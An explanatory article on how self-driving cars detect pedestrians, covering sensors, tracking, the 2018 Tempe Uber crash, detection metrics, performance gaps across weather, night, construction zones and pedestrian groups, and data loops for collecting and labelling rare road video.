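# Pedestrian detection in self-driving cars: how it depends on labelled video of changing weather, traffic and construction, and how its safety is shown

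## How a self-driving car finds people, and why it learns from labelled video

A self-driving car uses software to do some or all of a human driver's work. To steer and brake sensibly, the software needs a list of nearby objects, with the kind (car, cyclist, pedestrian), position and motion of each. The perception system produces this list from the readings of cameras and other sensors. Mistakes about pedestrians do the most harm. Pedestrians are also hard to recognise, because a person is small, changes shape with every step and can turn round in less than a second.

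Nobody has managed to write rules that pick out a person in every coat, posture and light, so engineers train a model to do it. They record road video, have people mark the pedestrians in it, and adjust the model until its marks agree with the human ones. The strengths and weaknesses of the resulting detector depend heavily on what the recordings contained.

"Self-driving" covers two different products. A driverless system does all the driving within its operating conditions, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and hours it is approved for, and nobody inside has to watch. Driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking on an ordinary family car, steers or brakes for a person who must watch the road the whole time. Both products have to detect pedestrians, but only driver assistance has a person who can, at least in principle, step in when the system misses someone. Waymo is deploying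 driverless robotaxis in 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that they keep encountering situations they were not prepared for.

### From a laser pulse to the brakes

Suppose a woman steps into the road 50 metres ahead. Cameras capture her colour and outline but don't directly measure her distance. Lidar measures it by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections. A pulse takes about a third of a microsecond to reach her and return. Radar times radio waves in the same way but gives a coarser picture. Uber's test cars in 2018 carried all three kinds of sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, counted eleven cameras, eight radars with a range of up to 180 metres, and one roof lidar with a range of over 100 metres. Combining readings from these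 sensors into one estimate is called sensor fusion.

The detector then has to find the pedestrian in the sensor readings. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), by Waymo and Google researchers, describes a baseline detector that is old now but easy to follow. It divides the ground around the car into 33-centimetre cells, sorts the laser reflections into them, and runs a neural network over the result as if it were a picture taken from above. Where the pattern resembles a person, the network outputs a confidence score and a box adjusted from a template 1.71 metres tall. Engineers choose the score below which the software ignores a box. Lowering this cut-off raises the detection rate (the share of people present that the detector finds), but the detector also reports more people who aren't there.

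Tracking joins the boxes detected in successive frames into one person's history. Sun and colleagues' tracker keeps ten numbers for each object, covering its centre, size, heading and velocity. It assumes that the velocity will stay constant until the next frame, a tenth of a second later, and pairs each predicted box with a new detection that overlaps it. Each match raises the track's score, up to a maximum of 3, and each frame without a match lowers it by 0.3. If a parked van hides the woman, a track with the maximum score lasts ten frames, or one second, before its score reaches zero.

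The software uses the track to predict where she will go. It can project a straight line from her velocity, and many systems also assume that objects move as their kind usually does, for instance that a car follows its lane. If her predicted path crosses the car's, the planning software slows or steers the car. The NTSB calculated that Uber's car, travelling at 44 mph, needed 2.1 seconds of maximum braking to stop, or roughly 21 metres. Every earlier step has to finish while the car is still at least that far from her.

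Some newer systems drop these separate stages. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes "end-to-end" systems, which go straight from sensor readings to driving actions and need fewer labels for the steps in between. These systems still learn from recorded driving. The Waymo dataset released with the paper pairs each training clip with the path the car took over the next five seconds, and for some clips human raters also scored alternative paths from 0 to 10. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that separate stages are easier to interpret and debug, which matters a good deal after a crash.

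### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to catch the system's mistakes. The road was dry and had street lighting, but there was no crosswalk where she crossed. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, at about 107 metres, several times the distance the car needed to stop. The log in the NTSB's accident report shows how the software used up that time.

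| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
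| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Without them it could not measure her speed, so it treated her as standing still in another lane. When a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the software applied its assumption for that class, which was that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane travel along it. Both assumptions failed to predict that she would cross the road. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Even a correct classification would have helped only if it had lasted long enough for the software to measure her walking speed.

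The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. When the delay began, the car had roughly 22 metres left and needed about 27 to stop at the hardest braking the software allowed. After the delay, the software planned only a gentle slowdown, because it did not brake hard if doing so would only make a crash less severe. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

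The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, a driver-assistance feature, was off because Uber feared that its radar would interfere with Uber's radar. Volvo's later simulations suggested that the braking might have prevented the crash or reduced its force.

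This may have been partly a failure of training data. If the detector had settled on "pedestrian" early, the rest of the software would have had a stable label to work with. When Uber replayed the sensor data through its September 2018 software, the new version classified her correctly at 88 metres and braked in time. But the rule that wiped the history and the missing allowance for mid-block crossings were design choices, and more labelled video would not have changed them. The scene was not exotic either, since Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times and its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block.

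### What a label holds, and what video adds

A label is a mark on recorded sensor data showing what is there and where. For the Waymo dataset that Sun and colleagues describe, trained annotators drew a three-dimensional box around each vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and sign within 75 metres. Each box is defined by seven numbers, three for its centre, three for its size and one for its heading. Each object keeps the same identifying number throughout a 20-second clip, recorded at ten frames a second. The annotators drew flat boxes on the camera images separately. The dataset has 2.8 million three-dimensional pedestrian boxes but only about 23,000 pedestrian tracks, so each track has about 120 boxes on average, covering twelve seconds.

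In supervised training, the model proposes boxes for a labelled frame, a formula turns their mismatch with the annotators' boxes into a single number, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce that number. Nothing else in the procedure defines a person, so the detector learns the annotators' rulings on doubtful cases. These rulings can involve fine distinctions. Under the labelling guide in *SearchAD* (2026), a dataset of rare objects in driving images, someone in a helmet or a high-visibility vest of any colour counts as a construction worker, but police officers, firefighters and refuse collectors in similar vests are excluded as look-alikes.

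Labelling whole clips costs far more than labelling scattered photographs, but the main benefit is that clips show motion. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 14 centimetres between frames, less than half a cell in Sun and colleagues' grid, so it is hard to judge speed from two frames. Over half a second, the person moves 70 centimetres. The software can use that shift only if it knows that the boxes belong to the same person, and Uber's car repeatedly lost that connection. Engineers can use the identifying numbers in the labels to train and test the software's ability to keep it.

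Video also helps annotators label people who are hidden in a single frame, such as someone who has just walked behind a parked van. Sun and colleagues mention boxes that contain no laser reflections, which they leave out when they score detectors. Annotators could presumably place many of these boxes only because they had seen the object earlier or later in the clip.

### When the road differs from the recordings

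A detector can score well on roads like those in its training video and badly elsewhere. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. Sun and colleagues measured its effect by training the same kind of lidar detector on data from different places. They scored each detector from 0 to 100, based on how many people it found, how many of its detections were correct, and whether it got each person's heading right. On pedestrians in San Francisco, a detector trained there scored 47.6, and one trained on the suburbs of Phoenix and Mountain View scored 29.7.

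Some of that gap comes from the amount of training data, since the suburban set had 210,000 labelled pedestrian boxes and San Francisco's had 2 million. The reverse test suggests that quantity doesn't explain all of it. In the suburbs, the San Francisco detector scored 19.9 despite its larger training set, slightly below the 20.6 of the detector trained locally. Detectors have improved a great deal since 2019, so the absolute scores are out of date, but a labelled example from the area where the detector was tested was evidently worth many from elsewhere.

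The problem is most extreme in rare cases, which are individually uncommon but together account for much of the danger. Xu and colleagues searched 6.39 million miles of Waymo driving logs for them, using rules for categories such as construction, pedestrians, and debris or animals on the road. About 0.1% of the miles matched. Human reviewers then rejected most of the matches, leaving about 0.03%, or roughly one mile in 3,000. The search relied on labels that Waymo's own software had produced automatically, so it could easily miss people the software had failed to detect. What counts as rare also depends on who is recording. In the dataset behind *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), 88% of the scenes are from daytime, so night driving is classed as a rare case even though it is common on real roads.

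### Weather, traffic and construction

Weather changes the sensor signal before any software processes it. Fog and rain reflect laser pulses back to the car, and Sun and colleagues found that a weak, stretched-out reflection is a strong sign of a spurious detection. Snow ranges from a light dusting to a whiteout, according to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), and it also covers the road and piles up along the kerb.

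Traffic changes who is visible and how people move, but it doesn't affect the sensor signal itself. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports tests of several pedestrian detectors on people with different parts of the body hidden. Hiding the lower body, as a parked car does, made the largest difference to the miss rate, an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. The detectors also did worse on people standing with their legs together, a common posture for someone waiting at a crossing.

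Construction changes the road. Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024), in *ROADWork Dataset*, argue that no two construction zones are alike, since cones and barriers cut across the painted lanes and temporary rules replace the usual ones. In one of their clips, a worker holds up a STOP sign and then turns it to SLOW. A system that correctly labelled "worker" and "sign" in every frame could still drive wrongly. Public training data was scarce. nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, had only 19 sequences with construction zones. Ghosh and colleagues' collection covers more than 5,000 zones, but nearly all were filmed in daylight and fair weather, so it does little to help a system recognise a road crew on a wet night.

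People also look different in construction zones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, tested pedestrian emergency braking on ordinary cars and warned in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that the clothing that helps drivers notice road workers may hide them from these systems. The result may not apply to driverless cars, which have different sensors and software.

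Makers tend to combine remedies. Waymo describes preparing for snow with tens of thousands of miles of winter driving, three kinds of sensor, simulation, and rules about when its cars will operate. People disagree about which remedy to rely on most. Those who put data first would record and label more road video, especially of conditions that existing video rarely shows. Others would add different kinds of sensor, so that lidar, radar or a heat camera can detect a person whom an ordinary camera misses. People who doubt that hand labelling can ever keep up would generate the missing scenes by computer and build on models already trained on large general collections of images. The most cautious would limit where and when the car drives, keeping it out of conditions it cannot yet handle.

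## How missed pedestrians are measured

Choosing between these remedies requires knowing how many people a detector misses, and in what conditions. Counting misses requires a rule for when a detector has found someone, because its box almost never matches the annotators' box exactly.

### Boxes, rates and scores

A pedestrian usually counts as found if the detector's box overlaps the annotators' box enough. The overlap, called "intersection over union", is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the annotators' box is 60 pixels wide and 150 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels to the right. The boxes share 40 × 150 = 6,000 pixels and together cover 80 × 150 = 12,000, so the overlap is 50%. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors and counted a person as found if the overlap exceeded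 50%, the standard threshold. This allows a sideways error of about a third of the box's width. Some driving benchmarks require 75%, which for this box allows an error of less than nine pixels.

Suppose a set of test images contains 200 people. The detector reports 170 people, and 150 of those reports match a real person. Its detection rate (papers call it "recall") is 150 out of 200, or 75%, so its miss rate is 25%. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 150 out of 170, or 88%. The detector has missed 50 people and made 20 false reports. On the road, a miss may lead the car to hit someone, and a false report may make it brake unnecessarily.

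Both rates depend on the confidence cut-off, sometimes heavily, so a miss rate means little without it. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, a detector called ALFNet missed 7% of people when every box counted, however low its score, and 61% when only boxes scoring 0.75 or more counted. For another detector, Cascade R-CNN, the same change raised the miss rate from 1.2% to 10.8%.

Average precision (AP) avoids this problem by combining results from all the cut-offs. At a higher cut-off, the detector above might find 100 of the 200 people in 105 reports, a detection rate of 50% at 95% precision. At a lower one, it might find 180 people in 400 reports, which is 90% at 45% precision. AP is the area under the curve of precision against detection rate. Treating the curve as three steps gives 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.45, or about 0.76. The last 10% of people add nothing because the detector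 misses them at every cut-off. The number in AP50 or AP75 is the overlap threshold as a percentage, and "mean AP" is the average over several kinds of object.

A car on the road, however, runs at one cut-off, and AP does not measure how many people the detector misses there. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a work in progress, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) took a ready-made detector, left it unchanged, and looked for the cut-off at which it would miss no more than 20% of objects. On BDD100K, a large collection of US driving images, a cut-off chosen on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Cut-offs chosen separately for night-time conditions brought the miss rate back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Between 11% and 18% of objects were missed at every cut-off they tried. These figures cover all road objects, not only people, and tracking would presumably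 discard many of the false alarms because they don't persist from frame to frame.

Taylor and colleagues propose making the trade-off between missed objects and false alarms explicit. Let λ be the number of false alarms you would accept to avoid one missed object, and let *p* be the probability that a given box contains a real object. Keeping the box adds 1 − *p* false alarms on average, and dropping it adds *p* misses, which are as bad as λ*p* false alarms. So the car should keep the box whenever *p* is at least 1/(1 + λ). If one miss is as bad as nine false alarms, the car should keep every box with at least a 10% chance of being real. The rule only works if the probabilities are accurate, and somebody still has to choose λ.

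### What a pooled average leaves out

Most recorded driving takes place in fair weather, so a detection score pooled across all conditions mostly reflects performance in fair weather. Suppose a test set contains 9,500 people in clear weather and 500 in fog. A detector that finds 95% of the people in clear weather and 60% of those in fog scores 93% overall, and one that finds nobody in fog would still score 90%. The results for each condition have to be reported separately to avoid this.

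The same arithmetic applies to Li and colleagues' data. They labelled 20,115 people by age, of whom 591 were children. Averaged over the eight detectors, the miss rate was 43.9% for children and 23.8% for adults. Weighting these rates by the number of people in each group gives a pooled miss rate of 24.3%, half a point above the adult rate.

### Runs of misses, and the distance left to stop

At ten frames a second, a person in view for three seconds appears in 30 frames, and a detector that finds them in 24 has a detection rate of 80%, whichever six it misses. If the six are scattered, tracking fills the gaps. The tracker that Sun and colleagues describe maintains a well-established track through almost a second of missed frames. But if the detector misses the first six, there is no track to maintain, and the car detects the person 0.6 seconds late. At 25 mph (11.2 metres a second), it travels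 nearly 7 metres in that time.

Misses tend to come in runs because their causes, such as the pedestrian's coat, fog or a parked van, are still there in the next frame. If each frame had an independent 20% chance of a miss, ten misses in a row would occur about once in ten million tries. A score that treats each frame separately does not distinguish scattered one-frame misses from a pedestrian missed for a whole second.

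A more useful measure would be to compare the distance at which the detector first reports a person, and keeps reporting them, with the distance the car needs to stop. The hardest braking that Uber's software allowed in Tempe works out at roughly 7 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car doing 25 mph stops in about 9 metres (speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate). If detection, tracking and planning take half a second, the car covers another 5.6 metres before it starts to brake, so the first lasting detection has to come at about 15 metres or more. If a wet road halves the braking rate, that distance rises to about 23 metres. If the detector first finds someone at 12 metres on a dry road, the car has 6.4 metres left to brake in and hits them at about 13 mph.

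These calculations can also be used to check whether a benchmark excludes people the car needs to detect. Li and colleagues, following common practice, counted only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. With a camera 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree view, a 1.7-metre adult is 50 pixels tall at about 57 metres. That is far more than the distance a car needs to stop at 25 mph. At 70 mph, however, the same calculations give a stopping distance of about 85 metres, so the size rule would exclude people the car already needed to detect. Excluding half-hidden people is harder to justify at any speed, because someone stepping out from behind a van is half-hidden just when the car needs to detect them.

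### Fogged pictures, real fog and dummies on a track

Researchers test detectors in bad conditions in three ways. The easiest is to degrade clear images by computer. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) mentions two benchmarks that do this, ImageNet-C for image recognition and a later one for object detection, in which the corruptions sharply reduced performance. For fog, Taylor and colleagues cite Foggy Cityscapes, a set of clear German street scenes with fog added by formula. Each pixel becomes a blend of its original brightness *J* and the brightness *A* of the fog: *I* = *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*), where *t* = e^(−β*d*), *d* is the distance to the object and β is the thickness of the fog. With β at 0.03 per metre, 55% of the contrast remains at 20 metres and 22% at 50 metres.

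Because the clear and foggy versions show the same street and the same people, the original labels still apply and any drop in score comes from the fog. A tester can also increase β in steps until the detector fails. But the formula adds only uniform daytime fog. It doesn't simulate droplets on the lens, glare from oncoming headlights, or people with hoods and umbrellas.

Real recordings contain all of that, but few exist. DAWN, a collection of traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, has 1,027 released images. Taylor and colleagues could use 889 of them, including 256 in fog. On DAWN, a single cut-off for all weathers missed 25% of objects in fog, above their 20% limit, while separate cut-offs for each weather kept misses to about 19%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. ACDC, a set of driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, is larger but includes only 238 labelled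 people in fog. Real recordings also lack an exact clear-weather match. When the camera car returns to the same street on a clear day, the traffic and people have changed, so a low score on the snow pictures may be due to the snow or to a busier street.

In a track test, a real car drives at a dummy, and testers record whether the car stops. The result depends on the whole system, from the sensor to the brakes, including the detection distance that image scores leave out. But track tests cover few situations. One dummy crosses a dry, straight road at a right angle, a few dozen times, in front of a handful of car models. When a car fails, the testers usually can't tell which step went wrong.

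### Trained in sunshine, tested in the dark

Mahin and colleagues directly measured distribution shift caused by weather. They trained five detectors only on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, then tested them on ACDC without adjustment. The table gives the results on people for YOLO11m, which did best on people in clear weather.

| Condition | People in test set | Precision | Detection rate | AP50 |
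|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day (BDD100K) | 4,242 | 75% | 55% | 0.64 |
| Fog | 238 | 72% | 45% | 0.57 |
| Rain | 1,826 | 72% | 42% | 0.49 |
| Snow | 778 | 81% | 47% | 0.58 |
| Night | 829 | 74% | 36% | 0.42 |

The detection rate fell by a third from clear days to night, while precision hardly changed. At night the detector's reports were right about as often, but it missed more people. It also missed 45% of people on clear days, though many of them may have been far away, since Mahin and colleagues mention no minimum size for pedestrians.

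The study's largest night-time drop, 62.9%, is for the weakest of the five detectors and covers cars, buses, trucks and people together. For people alone, AP50 fell by between 35% and 49% at night. YOLO11m's score fell by 54% over all four classes and by 35% for people. The four-class average gives each class equal weight, so the night set's 22 trucks, on which the score fell by 91%, count as much as its 829 people. This makes the night-time problem look worse for pedestrians than it is, unlike in the fog example, where the average hid a problem.

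Relative drops can also mislead when detectors start from different scores. Faster R-CNN, an older design, kept 80% of its clear-weather score across the four bad conditions, the best of the five. But its clear-weather score was lower, and its AP50 for people at night was 0.31, well below YOLO11m's 0.42.

These differences may not be due to weather alone, because every clear image came from one dataset and every bad-weather image from another, so the streets and cameras changed too. Several detectors scored better on buses in fog than on clear days, which suggests that ACDC's fog scenes are in some respects easier. With only 238 people in the sample as well, the apparently small effect of fog is weak evidence. The night result is more reliable, because Taylor and colleagues also found many more misses at night, using only BDD100K. Even so, no company would deploy a detector trained only on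 sunny days. The figures measure how much worse detection gets when training data is missing, and a production system should do better.

Mahin and colleagues also checked whether the confidence scores could be trusted. They grouped detections by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its detections that were correct. Averaged over all groups, the mismatch for YOLO11m was very low, at 0.021 on clear days and 0.014 at night. For DETR, the weakest detector, it rose from 0.44 to 0.58. YOLO11m's scores stayed reliable even though it found far fewer people at night, because this check covers only the boxes a detector reports. A missed person has no score, so software that relies on the detector's confidence as a warning gets no signal from the misses.

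### Too few people to score

Missed pedestrians in construction zones are hard to measure because suitable data is scarce. Ghosh and colleagues' large collection contains only ordinary camera images, so it can't be used to test detectors that use lidar. To fill that gap, Xie, Rößle and colleagues drove a car with six cameras and a lidar through a construction zone on a German motorway, by day and by night (*WorkIng*, 2026). Annotators drew tracked boxes on five frames for each second of recording, producing over 12,000 labelled frames and 227,399 boxes.

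Only 1,385 of the daytime boxes mark pedestrians, and they cover 53 individuals. The night recordings have 39 pedestrian boxes, from two people. Xie and colleagues judged this too few for a reliable score and left pedestrians out of the night results, along with buses and motorcycles. The results therefore don't show how well any of the detectors would find a road worker there after dark.

By day, a camera-only detector reached an AP of 0.12 on pedestrians, against 0.71 for a lidar-only detector and 0.64 for one that fused both. Xie and colleagues match boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground instead of by overlap in the image, so a detector that spots a worker but places him too far from his true position gets no credit under the tighter limits. The camera model's score therefore doesn't mean that it found 12% of people. Cameras are worst at judging depth, and across all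 classes the camera model's matched boxes were 0.87 metres out on average, against 0.21 for lidar. The penalty is fair, because distance matters a great deal for braking. The evidence is thin, though, because a tenth of the recording was reserved for testing and the pedestrian scores probably rest on about five people.

Dropping a class also distorts comparisons. Over the four classes included in the night average, the lidar detector's score fell from 0.89 by day to 0.78 at night, mostly because of trailers. Its overall daytime average was 0.76, because that figure covers seven classes, including pedestrians and buses, on which it did worse. Xie and colleagues warn against comparing the 0.76 and 0.78 directly. They trained separate models for day and night, so the smaller amount of night training data may explain some of the fall.

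These measurements all come from one stretch of road. Xie and colleagues explain that they covered a single varied site in depth because recording a German construction zone requires the authority's approval and the layout can change from week to week. In the same tests, a lidar detector trained only on general driving data scored 0.45 by day, against 0.76 for one trained on the zone. A detector trained on this zone may well show a similar drop in another.

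### Reflective clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) based its warning about road workers' clothing on a track test. Researchers drove three 2023 cars at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the track in the dark. They varied the dummy's clothes and the lighting at the crosswalk, from none to 20 lux, the federally recommended level. The table shows the average speed reduction for two of the cars on low beams, with 100% meaning a full stop.

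| Car | Lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on limbs | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the dummy with strips on its arms and legs, a pattern similar to that on road workers' outfits. Over the whole test, the Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%. The third car, a Subaru Forester, avoided every collision but one, so the problem isn't inherent to the technology. David Kidd, who ran the study, thinks the moving strips probably interfered with the sensors, though IIHS does not know why.

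The results are irregular, which makes it risky to predict performance in one condition from another. More light sometimes made detection worse, as with the Honda and the dummy in white. The Honda had also earned an "advanced" grade in IIHS's regular night-time rating, but that test uses a dummy in a black shirt and blue trousers, so the grade did not show how the car would respond to reflective strips.

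IIHS put its strips on black clothing, not on the orange or yellow that workers normally wear. The motoring association AAA later tested clothing that met the official US high-visibility standard. Its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) covers four cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years, also at 25 mph. In daylight the clothing did not worsen the results, and the cars avoided 95% of collisions. At night its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Both tests, on different cars, found that clothing designed for visibility can defeat some systems in the dark, though neither included a driverless car.

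At night, the share of collisions avoided when the pedestrian wore ordinary clothing rose from 0% in AAA's 2019 test to 60%. AAA tested only four cars on a dry airfield, so its results can't show that the technology is "significantly reducing crashes" at night, as AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, a news report by the US state highway officials' association, concludes. IIHS research on real crashes found that the technology reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but had a negligible effect on dark roads, though newer cars may do better. More than 75% of US pedestrian deaths happen after dark, according to AASHTO Journal, and vehicles struck and killed an average of 23 roadside assistance workers a year from 2020 to 2024.

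### Differences by skin tone and age

A pooled score won't show whether detectors miss some groups of people more than others. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) made the best-known early claim of such a gap in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*. They sorted people in BDD100K images into lighter and darker skin, using a scale that dermatologists developed to predict sunburn, and scored eight detectors on each group. At 75% overlap, average AP was 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. The gap persisted when they removed people who were partly hidden.

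At 50% overlap, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4, so the detectors found both groups about equally often but drew looser boxes around darker-skinned people. A loose box can matter for judging distance, but it is a much less serious failure than missing someone. The sample was also small, with 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people large enough to classify in the test images. Wilson and colleagues give the margin of error as the square root of ln(1/0.05)/*n*, which for 100 people is about 17 points, more than the gap. They estimated that confirming a gap of five points would take 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people.

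In August 2023, King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) announced that detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians. The announcement is still online, but its figure came from an early version of Li and colleagues' study and is not in the later version. There, the average miss rates are 30.2% for lighter-skinned people and 29.7% for darker-skinned people, and the difference is not statistically significant. Three of the eight detectors showed a significant gap, but they missed lighter-skinned people more often. Li and colleagues used the 50% overlap rule, so their result fits Wilson and colleagues' near-tie at the same threshold. The two studies are not independent, since both rely on skin-tone labels for BDD100K.

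The gap in miss rates between children and adults has held up. All eight detectors tested by Li and colleagues missed children significantly more often than adults. Children appear smaller in the image, which probably explains much of the gap, but that does not make a child at a given distance any safer.

The size of the gap between missed adults and missed children depends on how it is measured. Cascade R-CNN, one of the best detectors, missed 5% of adults and 27% of children, while PRNet, the worst, missed 45% and 61%. The gap is 21 percentage points for Cascade R-CNN and 17 for PRNet. As a ratio, it is about five to one for Cascade R-CNN and less than one and a half to one for PRNet. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* uses Cohen's *h*, which gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. For two miss rates *a* and *b*, it is twice the difference between arcsin √*a* and arcsin √*b*, which comes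 to 0.63 for Cascade R-CNN and 0.33 for PRNet. Cascade R-CNN missed fewer children than PRNet but had a wider gap by all three measures.

In daylight the detectors missed about 17% of both men and women. At night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. Li and colleagues don't establish the cause of this gap.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy*, from 2025, studied pedestrians' poses rather than traits such as age, using 194,909 labelled pedestrians from 31 European cities. Its tests found that detectors do worse on people whose legs are hidden or held together, and on people seen from the side, as they are when crossing in front of the car. The researchers repeated the analysis on people at least 110 pixels tall to check that the pose effects were not simply due to distance. Cascade R-CNN had both the lowest miss rate and the smallest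 differences between poses, the opposite of its result on age, so a detector that performs evenly across one trait may not do so across another.

A system can also treat some pedestrians worse than others after detecting them. Some researchers now propose letting general-purpose language models make driving decisions. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described 3,157 real street scenes in text, each with a pedestrian about to cross, and changed only the description of the pedestrian. Qwen-3, a small model, chose to stop 92% of the time when the text gave no gender, 61% when the pedestrian was female, and 10% when the pedestrian was "paralysed". GPT-4o, a much larger model, nearly always stopped, and most of its differences were not significant. These results are weak evidence about any particular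 car, because the models were off-the-shelf and answered written questions. But counting missed detections would not catch this failure, because the text already included the pedestrian.

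## The case for collecting and labelling more road video

Detectors do worst where their training video was thin, so the most direct remedy is to go and get the missing video. People who build datasets and run fleets argue that a team should find the scenes its model gets wrong, label some hundreds or thousands of them, and train again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a study by the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, put it this way: "a small increase in the quantity of long-tailed data can significantly improve" driving in the matching scenes. ("Long-tailed" is the papers' word for rare cases.)

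The missing scenes are hard to collect because they are rare. Suppose a fleet meets a road worker stepping backwards out of a closed lane once in 10,000 miles. A million miles then yields 100 examples. At an average of 20 mph, that takes 50,000 hours of driving, and if each encounter lasts 20 seconds, it produces 33 minutes of useful video. Collecting 1,000 examples takes 10 million miles, or 100 million if they must all be in rain and it rains on one mile in ten.

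A few test cars can't cover that distance, but a large fleet can. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Tesla's data system has taken in over 9 billion miles of driving with a person supervising, and Waymo draws on more than 100 million miles driven by its own software. At one encounter per 10,000 miles, 9 billion miles would contain 900,000 examples, though somebody would still have to find them.

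### The data loop

Companies look for cases their detectors miss, such as people under umbrellas at night, with a repeating process that engineers call a data engine or data loop. In *Mcity Data Engine*, Bogdoll, Ananta and colleagues (2025) list private versions at NVIDIA, Cruise and Tesla, and present an open one they built at the University of Michigan.

A car records far too much video to send all of it back, so software on board checks for signs of trouble: a human takes over, the car brakes hard, radar tracks something the camera detector hasn't marked, or an object's classification keeps changing. The car then saves and uploads the recording from the seconds before and after. The changing classifications in the Tempe crash would have triggered an upload. Waymo also runs a model it calls a "Critic", which flags poor driving in its recordings.

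A single clip of an umbrella is too little to train on, so engineers use it to search the stored video for similar scenes. Annotators or a labelling program mark the people in those scenes. The team then retrains the detector on the old and new examples together, because retraining only on the new ones tends to make it worse in other scenes.

The team then tests the retrained detector on umbrella scenes held back from training and on every earlier failure the team has kept. Retraining adjusts the whole model, so a detector that improves on umbrellas may get worse at spotting children, and a single overall score could easily hide the loss. If the new version passes, the team installs it in the cars and collects its mistakes for the next round.

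Bogdoll and colleagues ran one round of this on cameras at road junctions in Ann Arbor. Their search kept only images with several pedestrians or cyclists, which discarded 99.34% of the stream. They labelled 100 of the remaining frames, nearly doubling their stock of labelled people to 2,352, and retrained a small detector. Leaving out dense crowds, the snapshot with the best AP50 scored 17% higher than the old detector on that measure but found about 2% fewer people. They recommend a different snapshot from the same training run, which found 13% more people and raised AP50 by 14.5%, though its precision fell by 6%. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because they picked each snapshot by its score on the same images they used to report results, but they are still large for 100 labelled frames.

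### Choosing what to label

Engineers have several ways of choosing which frames to label. The easiest uses the detector's uncertainty. If *p* is its confidence that a box holds a person, the quantity −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) is largest at *p* = 0.5, and the team labels the images where it is high. This finds doubtful boxes, but Mahin and colleagues' night-time results suggest that it does not find people the detector misses outright.

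A team can find some missed pedestrians by comparing the output of two or more models, or two sensors, on the same scene and keeping the mismatches, such as a pedestrian in the lidar boxes who is absent from the camera boxes, or a track that vanishes for ten frames and comes back. This method fails when every model misses the same person.

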